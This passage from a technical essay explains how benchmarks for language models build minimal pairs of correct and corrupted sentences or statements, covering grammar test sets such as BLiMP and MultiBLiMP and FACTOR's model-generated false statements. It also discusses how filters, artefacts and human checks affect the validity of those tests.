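ContraWSD, the word-sense test by Rios and colleagues, uses the same idea. The program replaces the English translation of an ambiguous German word with a translation of another of its meanings, so that "queue" becomes "snake". Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, describe the German–English part as 7,200 ambiguous words in context, covering 84 senses. All of the words are nouns. With verbs, the sentence structure might have shown which meaning was right, since different meanings may take different objects. The designers also tried to avoid variants that a system could reject on grammatical or phonological grounds, presumably including "an" before "snake". The rule needs a list of senses with their translations, which a parser can't supply, so this kind of test is harder to extend to new words than an agreement test.

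### One rule for a hundred languages

The rules in LingEval97 depend on detailed knowledge of German. For MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues wanted a rule that would work in languages none of them spoke. They chose agreement in number, person and gender between a subject and its verb or participle, and produced more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages.

A program can make corrupted variants from two public resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks, which are texts annotated with the grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. UniMorph contains tables of inflected forms. The program takes a verb from a treebank sentence and looks up the form that differs only in a feature such as number. In one English pair, the delicacy of the light "also affects me" in the correct variant and "also affect me" in the corrupted one.

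The program also has to determine whether and when a language requires agreement. In Dutch, for example, "you make" is "jij maakt" when the subject comes first but "maak jij" when the verb comes first. A rule that ignored word order would treat one of these correct forms as an error, and the test would then penalize a model for preferring it.

Jumelet and colleagues settle the matter with statistics. For each language and word order, they count how often, say, a singular subject has a singular verb in the treebank. They accept the agreement rule only if a binomial test shows that the true share is above 90%, at a significance level of 0.1. If a language had a true share of exactly 90%, the probability that $n$ singular subjects in a row would all have singular verbs is

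$$0.9^{\,n}$$

This is 0.109 for 21 subjects and 0.098 for 22. In the usual one-sided form of the test, a language therefore needs at least 22 examples, even with no exceptions, before its pairs can enter the set. This can exclude a real agreement rule in a language with a small treebank.

The threshold also lets some bad pairs through. If 5% of the singular subjects in a language properly take a plural verb, a large treebank will still pass the test, and some of the corrupted variants will be correct sentences. Jumelet and colleagues plan to make the counts depend on further properties, such as whether the subject is animate, which should catch some of these cases.

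They also remove nouns that look the same in the singular and the plural. "The deer walks" and "The deer walk" are both correct, so the pair can't test subject-verb agreement.

#### Rarer constructions

Güven and colleagues took the same treebanks beyond agreement, to negative polarity items. These are expressions such as "anymore" and "ever", which are acceptable in "She does not drink milk anymore" but not in "She drinks milk anymore". The corrupted variant keeps the polarity item and loses whatever allowed it. Depending on the language and the sentence, the program does one of the following:

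- It removes the negation, as in a Ukrainian sentence meaning that he never hit anyone.
- It gives the verb its positive form, since Turkish marks negation inside the verb.
- It replaces a word with a positive counterpart, such as Swedish "få" (few) with "några" (some).
- It turns a question back into a statement, so that "Have you sent this to congress yet?" becomes "You have sent this to congress yet."

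Güven and colleagues produced 12,866 pairs in 33 languages but, unlike Jumelet and colleagues, could not use one procedure for every language. When a language had no published list of polarity items, they searched the treebank for pronouns, determiners and adverbs that occurred mostly in negative contexts. This works well for languages such as Polish, where the word for "nobody" normally requires a negated verb. English "any" is harder because it can also appear without negation, as in "any child can do it". Speakers who checked samples flagged far more pairs in English and German than in languages like Polish.

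Found text also supplies rare constructions very unevenly. The set has 4,199 pairs for Russian, 13 for Hungarian and 6 for Indonesian.

The method did not work for some polarity items. "Ever" is also acceptable after "if", as in "If she ever drinks milk again, I will be surprised". Deleting "if" would make the whole sentence ungrammatical, not only the use of "ever", so Güven and colleagues left out such conditionals, as well as comparisons.

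### Errors that people make

A rule can produce errors that people would not make. ScaLA, an earlier Danish test, corrupts a sentence by deleting a word or swapping two words. Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *DaLA*, objected that such errors do not represent the mistakes Danes make. They added fourteen rules based on real mistakes and kept the two old edits as a fallback.

They began with a list of common problems that Danish language authorities publish for people seeking advice. They rated each from 0 to 5 on how easily a program could produce it, what type of error it was, and how likely the result was to be actually wrong. Then they checked how often each rule would apply. Confusing the adverbs "af" and "ad", for example, would have yielded only 18 sentences. The chosen errors include mixing up "ligge" (lie) and "lægge" (lay), using a subject pronoun for an object, and confusing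 the suffixes "-ende" and "-ene".

The program adds only one error to each sentence, so the order of the rules matters. It applies the rule that fits the fewest sentences first and the most general rules last, because the general rules would otherwise use up sentences needed for the rarer errors.

Barmina and colleagues used a grammar checker and then a native speaker to measure each rule's precision, the share of its corrupted sentences that are really unacceptable. Precision averaged about 0.957 across the rules, without weighting by how many sentences each one produced. The rules for "ligge" and "lægge" and two others reached 1.0. Replacing "he" or "she" with "it", or the reverse, reached 0.824, and the genitive rule reached only 0.8, so one in five of its edits left an acceptable sentence. Testers using the data should look at the rules individually and consider dropping the weakest.

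Realistic errors seem to be harder to detect. Barmina and colleagues had ten models classify single sentences from both Danish tests as acceptable or not, rather than rank pairs. Nine of the ten did worse on the new test, losing an average of 6 points on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The two models trained to reason before answering lost about 14. Part of the loss may come from corrupted sentences that are actually acceptable, since a model that accepts them is marked wrong. Nobody has published the precision of the older rules, so the size of that part is hard to estimate.

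I expect the choice of error to matter at least as much as the number of pairs. Barmina and colleagues report that nine of eleven models score 100% on the Danish part of MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement, so it can't distinguish between those nine.

### Found text and templates

All of these sets start from existing text. Warstadt and colleagues instead generated every sentence in BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of contrast. For each type, a linguist wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in both variants. A script then fills both variants with the same words, drawn from a vocabulary in which each entry is labeled with its grammatical properties and restrictions on meaning. If the script draws a verb that needs an object, for example, it also draws a suitable object.

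Besides supplying rare constructions, templates let the tester check one rule in two ways. To test agreement between determiner and noun, BLiMP corrupts phrases like "that chair" by changing either the noun ("that chairs") or the determiner ("those chair"). A model that merely prefers singular nouns would pass on the first kind of pair but have no advantage on the second, where the noun is the same in both variants.

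Making variants by rule produces odd sentences, such as the one about Sam and the glaciers. Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because both variants are equally odd and the difference between them still comes from the grammar. The account by Hu and colleagues supports this argument, since the improbability of the message cancels out of the comparison. But a model's accuracy on such sentences may differ from its accuracy on ordinary ones.

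A more serious weakness is that a large number of pairs can hide a lack of variety. BLiMP has 7,000 pairs on polarity items, but Güven and colleagues point out that all of them concern the word "ever". Their English set has only 212 pairs, but it uses real sentences with a range of polarity items and structures. More sentences from the same BLiMP template would reduce the random error in the score but would not test "anymore" or "at all".

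Generating pairs from templates still takes considerable manual work. Barbini, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues, in *BLiMP-IT* (2025), built a generator for Italian whose vocabulary comes from a corpus of about 2.4 million tokens, mainly children's stories, subtitles and speech to children. They had to mark by hand which nouns refer to living things, because this affects which Italian sentences are grammatical. They also revised the templates several times. At least two linguists then reviewed each pair, since some stiff or implausible sentences got past the automatic checks. At publication, the generator had produced 2,899 pairs for 18 of the 78 phenomena the team wanted to cover.

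Warstadt and colleagues decided against editing existing text partly because they thought the method of Linzen and colleagues, who switched verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, would work only for agreement. This was too pessimistic, since LingEval97 already had rules for particles, negation and names, and Güven and colleagues have since shown that polarity items are possible too. But the objection is still partly right, as the missing conditionals and the six Indonesian pairs show. Real sentences can also be corrupted by machine-translating them into a second language and back, but Warstadt and colleagues note that the tester then controls neither the kind nor the number of errors.

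Found text may already be in a model's training data, since news, Wikipedia and subtitles are all common sources. If a model has memorized the correct variant, it will prefer it to any altered copy, even if it has not learned the grammatical rule being tested. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian set that takes sentences from open text collections and edits them by rule, therefore includes a step to remove sentences that models may have seen in training. Newly generated sentences avoid this problem until the test set is public and ends up in training data.

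Sentences taken from existing text can also be wrong before anyone edits them. When speakers flagged pairs in the polarity set, the most common reason was that the original sentence was already odd or contained an idiom that the edit broke.

For a common phenomenon such as agreement, found text seems the better choice, because the tester can discard every doubtful sentence and still have thousands left. Found sentences are already varied, and the tester can keep the surrounding paragraph, which a template doesn't have. For a rare construction, or one where the two variants must match word for word, templates are often the only way to get enough items. The tester should then vary the templates before generating more sentences from each. Another option is to combine manual and automatic work, as in the Dutch set BLiMP-NL. According to Barmina and colleagues, linguists wrote ten pairs by hand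 for each type of contrast, and a large language model produced the other ninety.

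## Making false statements from true ones with a language model

Breaking subject-verb agreement makes any sentence ungrammatical, but changing a fact may not make a sentence false. "The Danube flows through Vienna" is true, and a program that swaps one city for another may turn it into "The Danube flows through Budapest", which is also true. The program may also produce "The Danube flows through Nairobi", which a model could score lower than the original without having learned the river's course, because the two names rarely appear together. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made training data by swapping names at random in Wikipedia paragraphs. The swaps kept the grammar intact but broke the usual patterns of which names occur together.

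A rule can be enough to make false statements if the facts are already in a table. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) starts from 1,208 true records that each hold a subject, a relation and an attribute, as a table of capitals might hold Paris, "capital of" and France. A program writes the true sentence from a template, then makes the false one by drawing another attribute that occurs with the same relation. The second sentence can still be true if the relation has several right answers, such as the languages a person speaks.

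News articles and encyclopedia entries don't come with such a table, so Muhlgay and colleagues had a language model write the false statements.

### How FACTOR builds an item

Their method, FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation), turns a collection of documents into test items with one correct variant and three corrupted ones. Each corrupted variant has to meet three requirements:

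- It contains a false claim.
- It is fluent and grammatical.
- It differs only slightly from the original.

If the false variants weren't fluent and close to the true statement, a model could pick out the correct one by its style. Muhlgay and colleagues also wanted variants that don't contradict themselves. If a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, changing the divorce date to 2009 makes a sentence that anyone can reject without having heard of the couple.

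The program picks one sentence of at least ten words from each document, excluding headlines, to be the correct variant. Everything before it becomes the prefix, which the model under test reads first. In the judge's example from the opening section, the prefix mentions Donne's appointment in 1982 as the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands, and the chosen sentence is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." The table gives one error of each type.

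| Error type | What changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who or what the statement is about | He became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands |
| Predicate | What happened | He declined the position of Chief Justice |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | In 1987 |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | After completing her term, she became |
| Link | How two events are connected | Before completing his term |

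Many sentences don't fit all five types. To find which types fit, a program that labels parts of speech finds nouns, verbs and pronouns, another finds dates and places, and words that connect events in time or by cause are matched against a fixed list. For each type that fits, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions, receives the sentence, a few worked examples and, for every type except links, the text just before the sentence.

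InstructGPT writes several contradictions in one response, because separate requests gave less varied ones. For each contradiction, it must first describe the edit, for example that "his" becomes "her", and then write out the whole sentence. Muhlgay and colleagues added this planning step to encourage small edits.

Two filters then remove bad candidates. The first is a natural language inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It compares the candidate with the original sentence, each preceded by the same context, and the program keeps the candidate if the estimated probability of a contradiction is above 0.6.

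The second filter uses GPT-2 Small, a model with about 110 million parameters, to remove candidates that are much less fluent than the original. A candidate $w$ stays if its average log-probability per token is no more than 0.2 below that of the correct variant $c$:

$$\frac{\log P(w)}{|w|} > \frac{\log P(c)}{|c|} - 0.2$$

Here $|w|$ and $|c|$ are the lengths in tokens. A gap of 0.2 per token adds up to 4 over twenty tokens, so a candidate can be about 55 times less probable than the original and still pass.

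The program then chooses three of the remaining false statements, covering as many error types as possible.

### The manual check

Muhlgay and colleagues built three test sets, one each from Wikipedia, Reuters news and experts' answers to questions in fields such as medicine and law. They then read a sample of the corrupted variants from each.

| Test set | Items | Corrupted variants read | False | Fluent | Self-consistent |
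|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2,994 | 414 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% |
| News | 1,036 | 300 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| Expert answers | 236 | 240 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 83.8% |

Each item has three corrupted variants, so small failure rates add up. If the failures on Wikipedia are random, about 7% of items contain at least one variant that isn't false, and a model can be marked wrong for preferring it. About a third contain at least one variant that contradicts itself. A model that rules out one such variant has three options left, so guessing gives it a 33% chance on that item instead of 25%.

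The weakness in self-consistency was already visible when Muhlgay and colleagues set the filters using 40 hand-labeled samples. Of the samples that passed the inference filter, 96% were contradictions, but only 78% of those that passed the fluency filter were both fluent and self-consistent. The fluency filter uses a small model's average probability, which is poor at detecting inconsistencies such as a divorce that comes before the wedding.

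### What the filters distort

The inference filter discards errors that the inference model fails to recognize, so it removes a much larger share of some types than others. At the threshold of 0.6 it removed 87.5% of the coreference errors. Muhlgay and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3 for this type, and the filter still removed 75%. In the finished Wikipedia set, coreference errors make up 4.4% of the corrupted variants and link errors 3.2%. Muhlgay and colleagues say these types are rarer because fewer sentences suit them, but the filter must also have reduced the number of coreference errors. Over 92% of the errors change an entity, a predicate or a circumstance, so a FACTOR score provides little information about the other two types.

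It can also let through a sentence that doesn't contradict the original. In one worked example in the prompt for entity errors, the original sentence credits one of a Madonna song's many remixes to the Pet Shop Boys, and the supposed contradiction credits one to Depeche Mode. Both could be true, but an inference model may still label them contradictory because the sentences are identical except for the band.

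Inference models are still a sensible tool for this step. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests automatic fact-checkers on answers with increasing amounts of factual error. Asking a language model to grade an answer generally tracked the amount of error less well than the other methods, one of which ran an inference model on each sentence.

The fluency filter removes the false variants to which GPT-2 Small assigns low probability, which are the ones GPT-2 Small would have ranked correctly. The remaining items are therefore harder for GPT-2 Small than an unfiltered set would be, and probably harder for models with similar training. A model trained on different text may assign low probability to some of the surviving variants and gain an advantage. GPT-2 Small was also one of the 17 models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested.

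Experiments on other test sets support this concern. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test items with one model at a time and scored 18 models on what remained. Scores fell most for models built on the filtering model, and the ranking of the 18 changed with the choice of filter. The filtering also favored items on which human annotators disagreed. The effect on FACTOR is probably milder, because its filter only sets a minimum for fluency and doesn't discard every item that GPT-2 Small gets right. A tester building a new set can average the fluency scores of several unrelated models, or at least use a model from outside the families under test.

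*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) picks false sentences separately for each model, choosing ones that the model rates as plausible. This makes the test demanding for every model, but their scores are harder to compare because each model is tested on different sentences.

### Scores in 2023

The best scores in 2023 were 58.0% on Wikipedia (GPT-NeoX-20B), 68.1% on news (OPT-66B) and 55.9% on the expert answers (OPT-30B), compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same family. The GPT-Neo family led on Wikipedia and the OPT family on news, which Muhlgay and colleagues attribute to the families' different training data. None of the models had trained on the source documents.

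All models did better on news than on the other sets. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the prefix gives more help in news because an article covers a specific event. FACTOR therefore seems to measure both how well a model uses the prefix and what it already knows. In the judge's example, a model can reject the variant in which Donne becomes the Queen's Representative in 1985 because the prefix gives 1982 as the date of that appointment. To reject 1987 as the date of the later post, the model usually has to know something about Donne.

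The scores also provide information beyond perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. GPT-J-6B had a slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia than OPT-66B, 7.4 against 7.6, but scored lower on FACTOR, 53.5% against 57.7%. OPT-66B also generated true text more often. Adding passages from a search engine to the models' input raised the Wikipedia score of every GPT-Neo and OPT model tested.

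A model can pass and still be wrong most of the time, because a fact usually has one right version and many wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct year, 1985, a probability of 20% and splits the other 80% evenly among ten wrong years. Each wrong year gets 8%, so the model passes when 1985 is compared with any three of them, but it would write a wrong year four times out of five.

Krestnikov measured this effect by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The program that made the errors could have produced about twelve different ones per problem, so it was possible to compare the correct solution with all of them:

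$$\text{share} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + \sum_i P(w_i)}$$

A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would have a share of 50%. The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, reached 59.0%. When Krestnikov counted only the one error that had appeared in training, the share rose to 77.6%, and the model ranked the correct solution above that error in 87.4% of pairs. A tester can't list every false version of a Wikipedia sentence, but can score many more than three for dates and numbers.

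### FACTOR as a yardstick

Researchers have since used FACTOR mainly to compare decoding methods, which change how a model chooses the next token from its internal computation. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested several contrastive decoding methods that compare the predictions of a model's last layer with those of an earlier one, based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Contrastive decoding is unrelated to contrastive evaluation.

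Sakai and colleagues report scores for newer models with ordinary decoding. In 2023, LLaMA-65B reached 72.1% on Wikipedia. On news, the much smaller Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 75.9% and 75.6%, although memorized articles may have helped them. These scores are only loosely comparable with the original ones, because Muhlgay and colleagues rank variants by average log-probability per token, while Sakai and colleagues describe only a comparison of log-likelihoods. All these models are now old, so the scores don't show how hard the sets would be for a current model.

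The decoding methods raised the Wikipedia score of LLaMA-7B from 58.3% to about 62% but lowered that of LLaMA-65B by one to two points. An established method called DoLa cut the score of Gemma-2-2B from 52.4% to 40.4%. Sakai and colleagues rightly list the reliance on multiple-choice tests as a limitation. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scored generated answers instead, and in its main comparison no published method of this kind did better than adjusting the randomness with which the model picks tokens.

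Muhlgay and colleagues also suggested training models on false variants. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) includes a similar prompt for making training data. A model rewrites the real continuation of a text, staying close to the original but adding factual errors or unsafe content.

### Newer ways to write the errors

InstructGPT wrote out each FACTOR variant in full, so it could change words that it had not planned to change. The prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by requesting only a list of replacements. Each entry pairs a piece of text that occurs exactly once in the document with the text to put in its place. A program makes the changes, so everything else stays identical. The wrong answer must be of the same kind as the right one. It must also be an answer for the year in question, not one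 that only becomes true later, such as the next office holder's name.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), a model makes short factual sentences false by rewriting one phrase, for example changing a birthplace from Scotland to Ireland, with instructions to avoid obvious falsehoods. In a check of sampled sentences, 99% were false. Longer documents need more checking. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o does a second pass over errors in financial reports and has to write out the formula behind each calculation error instead of just approving it. Five experts then review what is left.

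In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors into 623 complete machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then removed errors it judged too easy and searched the altered paper for the rest. The researchers discarded every error it found. After this and the remaining steps, 468 of GPT 5's 9,154 errors (about 5%) and 1,287 of Gemini's 4,025 (32%) were left.

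Xi and colleagues also checked 59 errors from each model by hand and accepted 57 of GPT 5's and 53 of Gemini's. Most of the rejected errors restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had. Such an edit would pass a fluency check and perhaps a contradiction check, so errors in a long text should be checked by readers who know the subject.

In FLAWS, a model must find the error in an altered paper without seeing a correct version. GPT 5 did best, with the error among its ten most suspicious passages in 39.1% of papers. The filter relied on the model that inserted the error, which could distort that model's result on its own errors, so Xi and colleagues excluded those cases from the ranking. The raw figures show no clear penalty for models searching for their own errors. Gemini found 23.4% of its own errors and only 13.6% of GPT 5's, but the other four models also had more trouble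 finding GPT 5's errors.

Using several models to write the errors may add less variety than expected. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) finds that different language models write similar wrong answers to exam questions, and that these generally differ from the ones people write.

Small edits may also be easier to notice than models' own errors. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests this on code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs, once with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and once with a bug that a program had inserted by changing one operator. The reviewers missed the language model's bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the inserted bug in 9 of 504. One likely reason is that a changed operator stands out, while a model's bug is surrounded by code that the model wrote to look right. FACTOR's variants fall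 between the two, since a model writes them but has to keep them close to the original.

A contrastive pair still needs a small edit, so testing how models handle realistic errors requires a second set. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for detecting models' false statements, warns that results on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. It describes a compromise, PsiloQA, a set made by withholding the text a model needs to answer a question, so that the model makes up an answer. The errors are the model's own, but the set contains too many caused by missing information.

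## Checking the pairs for artefacts

A faulty pair can distort a score in either direction. If the corrupted variant is also correct, a good model may fail the item. If the corrupted variant is clumsy, or the options give the answer away, a weak model may pass it. Faults that lower the score are easier to find, because people check a pair after a surprising failure but have little reason to check it after a pass.

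| Fault | Effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted variant is also correct | Good models fail | Ask people, and let them answer that both are correct |
| The corrupted variant is clumsy or has rarer words | Weak models pass | Score the pairs with an n-gram model, which uses only a few words at a time |
| The corrupted variant is shorter | Good models may fail, because a shorter text has a higher total | Swap a word instead of deleting one |
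| The options alone show which is right | Models pass without the context | Score the options with the context removed |
| The source text was in the training data | Models pass from memory | Use text newer than the model |

### Corrupted variants that are correct

Güven and colleagues found two faulty rules when an English speaker checked their pairs on polarity items. One rule deleted the negation from sentences containing "anyone". This can produce "She talks to anyone", which is acceptable if it means she will talk to whoever comes along, so they removed "anyone" from the English set. The other rule replaced "without" with "with". This worked before a noun, as in "with any sense of shame", but before a verb it produced "with saying anything". A model can score that lower than the correct sentence because of "with saying", even if it has not learned when "anything" is allowed.

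Speakers of 17 languages reviewed up to 30 pairs per language. A third were pairs on which models most strongly preferred the correct variant, a third were pairs on which they most strongly preferred the corrupted one, and the rest were random. In 61 of 638 judgements (9.6%), the speaker found that the pair did not show the intended contrast. The rate was 30% for English, 20% for German and 5% for Polish. These rates can't be taken as estimates for the whole set, since most of the sample came from the extremes. But checking the extremes is an efficient way to find faults, because a pair that strong models get badly wrong may be faulty, and one that is trivially easy for every model may contain an artefact.

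Sennrich checked only pairs that the best system had failed, taking 20 from each error category in LingEval97 and trying to pick the correct variant by hand. Some pairs had mistakes in the original human translation, and others were undecidable, such as one that depended on the gender of "the 20-year-old". Sennrich counted the undecidable pairs as human errors and estimated ceilings on human accuracy of 98.5% to 99.9%, depending on the category.

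If a person passes every pair that the system passes, the ceiling is

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - (1 - a)\,f$$

where $a$ is the system's accuracy and $f$ is the share of the sampled failures that the person also gets wrong. A ceiling close to 100% can hide a serious problem among the hardest pairs. On noun phrase agreement, the best system scored 98.7% and the ceiling is 99.4%. Those figures fit if the person also failed nine of the 20 pairs, because 1 − 0.013 × 0.45 is 0.994. Nearly half of the system's remaining errors in that category may therefore be faults in the test. On subject-verb agreement, a system score of 96.6% and a ceiling of 99.8% fit a single human failure in 20, so nearly all of the system's errors were real.

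A sample of failures can't reveal pairs that a system passes for the wrong reason. Warstadt and colleagues sampled from all the pairs in BLiMP instead. Twenty self-described native speakers in the United States judged five pairs of each type of contrast, making 6,700 judgements in all. The researchers kept a type only if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of its five pairs, and they rejected two types.

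Five pairs out of 1,000 is a small sample. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pairs of one type is faulty, and that the majority always notices a fault. The probability that the type passes is the probability of drawing no faulty pair or exactly one:

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-q)^5 + 5q(1-q)^4$$

A type with 10% faulty pairs passes the check 92% of the time, and one with 30% faulty pairs passes 53% of the time. The check is still reasonable for templates, because a bad template usually spoils most of its pairs. In found text, each sentence can go wrong in its own way, so a tester needs to read many more pairs.

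#### How many speakers, and what to ask them

The most thorough recent check is for Romanian. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) had linguists write about ten pairs for each of 50 grammatical phenomena, then asked 260 native speakers, mostly young university students, which variant in a pair was more natural. Between 50 and 56 people judged each pair. On pairs meant to contrast a grammatical with an ungrammatical sentence, people chose the sentence intended as grammatical in 96% of trials, and the majority chose it for 487 of 488 pairs.

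With that many judges, we can see where speakers themselves are unsure. In the Romanian set, they averaged only 81.4% on pairs about how different kinds of noun are marked as objects. A model that scores 80% on those pairs does about as well as a person, although the same score would be poor on most of the others. The check also led Popa and colleagues to review the pairs and leave out 13 items with flaws, such as a second agreement error in one sentence, and eight with no consistent right answer. One item was in both groups.

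A forced choice between two sentences doesn't show that the corrupted variant is wrong, however many people take part. If both sentences are correct but one is clumsy, nearly everyone will choose the other, and the pair will look valid. Popa and colleagues acknowledge that their forced choice measures only relative preference.

Popa and colleagues asked a better question about a further 6,000 pairs, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 had written from a few examples. Two or three annotators judged each pair and could answer that the intended sentence was correct, that both were, or that neither was. The researchers kept the 5,942 pairs on which the annotators agreed completely. They also report that two annotators agreed on whether to accept a pair in 97.4% of cases. At that rate, over 150 of the 6,000 pairs would normally be in dispute, but Popa and colleagues dropped only 58, so it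 is unclear how they settled the rest.

| Source | What people judged | Judges per pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | 5 pairs per type of contrast, 335 in all | 20 | Majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% |
| Güven and colleagues | 428 pairs in 17 languages | 1 to 4 | 9.6% of judgements flagged a fault |
| Popa and colleagues, linguists' pairs | 508 items | 50 to 56 | 96% of choices matched the intended answer |
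| Popa and colleagues, model-written pairs | All 6,000 | 2 or 3 | 5,942 kept |

For a new set, the wording of the question seems to matter more than the number of judges. Two speakers who can answer "both are correct" will find a corrupted variant that is actually correct, which fifty speakers in a forced choice would miss. Larger panels are useful for contrasts on which speakers may differ. Testers can also ask linguists whether a pair isolates the intended contrast, as RuBLiMP did with linguistics students. That question would catch "with saying anything", which ordinary speakers would rightly reject, but for a reason unrelated to the intended contrast.

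#### Pairs without a correct variant

A contrastive pair is not useful if neither sentence is correct. Some tests of social bias pair a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that names a different group, and treat a consistent preference for the stereotype as evidence of bias. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four sets of broadly similar pairs, two for language models and two for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found that the sets often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and that unstated assumptions affected what counted as a stereotype. They also found pairs with basic faults, including ungrammatical sentences.

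Hu and colleagues explain why the scores of such pairs are hard to interpret even when the sentences are well written. Replacing one group's name with another's changes the message, so the model may assign a higher probability to the first sentence simply because people write about the first group more often. Before collecting judgements, a tester should be able to write down the one way the two variants differ and why a difference in probability would be evidence about it. If two people write down different answers for the same pair, adding more judges won't fix the pair.

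### Clumsy, rare and short variants

An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it, using counts from a large text. A 5-gram model uses four:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_n) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_{i-4} \dots t_{i-1})$$

In "The price of the last few tickets has risen", a 5-gram model predicts the verb from only the four words before it, "the last few tickets", so it should prefer "have". If the model does well on a set of such agreement pairs, the pairs must contain cues that don't depend on finding the subject. A 5-gram model is a good detector of artefacts because it takes little compute to train and isn't expected to understand grammar.

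Warstadt and colleagues reported that a 5-gram model averaged 61.2% on BLiMP, where chance is 50%. The model scored 79.5% on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" against "broken", but only 36.9% on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply. On the multilingual polarity set, Güven and colleagues trained a separate 5-gram model for each of the 33 languages and got a similar average of 63.2%.

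Here too, some languages are far from the average, with the 5-gram models scoring 89.5% on Finnish and 89.1% on Lithuanian. For these two languages, the program kept the negation and replaced a word like "nobody" with one like "somebody". Güven and colleagues suggest that the resulting word sequences never occur in ordinary text, so a model can reject them from the neighboring words alone. A high score on the Finnish pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can connect a polarity item with a distant negation.

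Scores below 50% are also a warning. The 5-gram models scored 34.1% on Persian and 40.7% on Turkish, where negation is part of the verb. The corrupted variant uses the verb's positive form, which may be more common in general and so make the models favour that variant. These pairs are demanding because a good model has to overcome this frequency effect, but a weak model's failures may reflect only the frequency of the verb form.

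#### Splitting the score

A tester can keep the pairs that an n-gram model solves and report accuracy on them separately. Güven and colleagues did this for the 8,456 pairs that the 5-gram models ranked correctly and the 4,356 that they ranked incorrectly. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the first group and 87.7% on the second. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, and 2.8 points for Gemma-3-27B. The larger model scored 96.1% on the pairs that the 5-gram models failed, which local word sequences can't explain. Whether an n-gram model could solve a pair predicted larger models' errors better than any other property that Güven and colleagues examined, including distance and the type of language.

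The harder subset needs its own human check. If a corrupted variant is also correct, an n-gram model will often score it higher than the original, so this subset probably has a larger share of faulty pairs. Some of the 87.7% average may reflect those pairs.

An n-gram model also misses some differences. Popa and colleagues compared Romanian pairs written by linguists with pairs written by Claude. Four pretrained models, two Romanian and two multilingual, scored between 3 and 9 points higher on Claude's pairs. EuroLLM-9B, for example, scored 82% on the linguists' pairs and 91% on Claude's. But none of the trigram models in the study, which use only the two preceding words, scored higher on Claude's pairs. One possible reason for the pretrained models' higher scores is that a language model writes typical sentences, which are easier for other language models. The linguists may also have written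 harder examples of the same phenomena. To separate these explanations, a tester could have linguists write new pairs to the same instructions that Claude received.

#### Matching words for frequency

If the edit replaces a content word, a model may prefer the original only because the new word is rarer. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, which tested whether small models had learned what verbs mean. They replaced the main verb in sentences from held-out text with up to five others of the same grammatical form and from the same frequency band in the training data. For example, "You can sit out here by me" became "You can try out here by me". This produced 140,000 pairs for each of four kinds of text, including speech to children and Wikipedia.

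They also tested models on pairs made from a different kind of text than the models had trained on. If the replacement procedure had left a general cue, such as awkward phrasing that any model could detect, the models should have done well on all four sets. The models did well only on pairs from the kind of text they had trained on. This is good evidence against a general cue, but it doesn't exclude cues specific to one kind of text, such as fixed phrases that occur in both the training and the held-out parts.

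In the same paper, Padovani and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement verb can be acceptable, since matching verbs by frequency does nothing to make a sentence wrong. They argue that the altered sentences are less plausible on average, which is enough for their purpose of comparing models trained on different text. The scores can't show what share of verbs a model has mastered, because nobody knows what score a model would get if it had mastered them all.

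#### Deleting or swapping

Deleting a word leaves the corrupted variant with one fewer token, so its total log-probability has one fewer negative term. If "not" had a probability of 0.1 where it stood, removing it raises the total by 2.3, before any effect on the words that follow. The model passes only if the deletion lowers the total log-probability of those words by more than 2.3.

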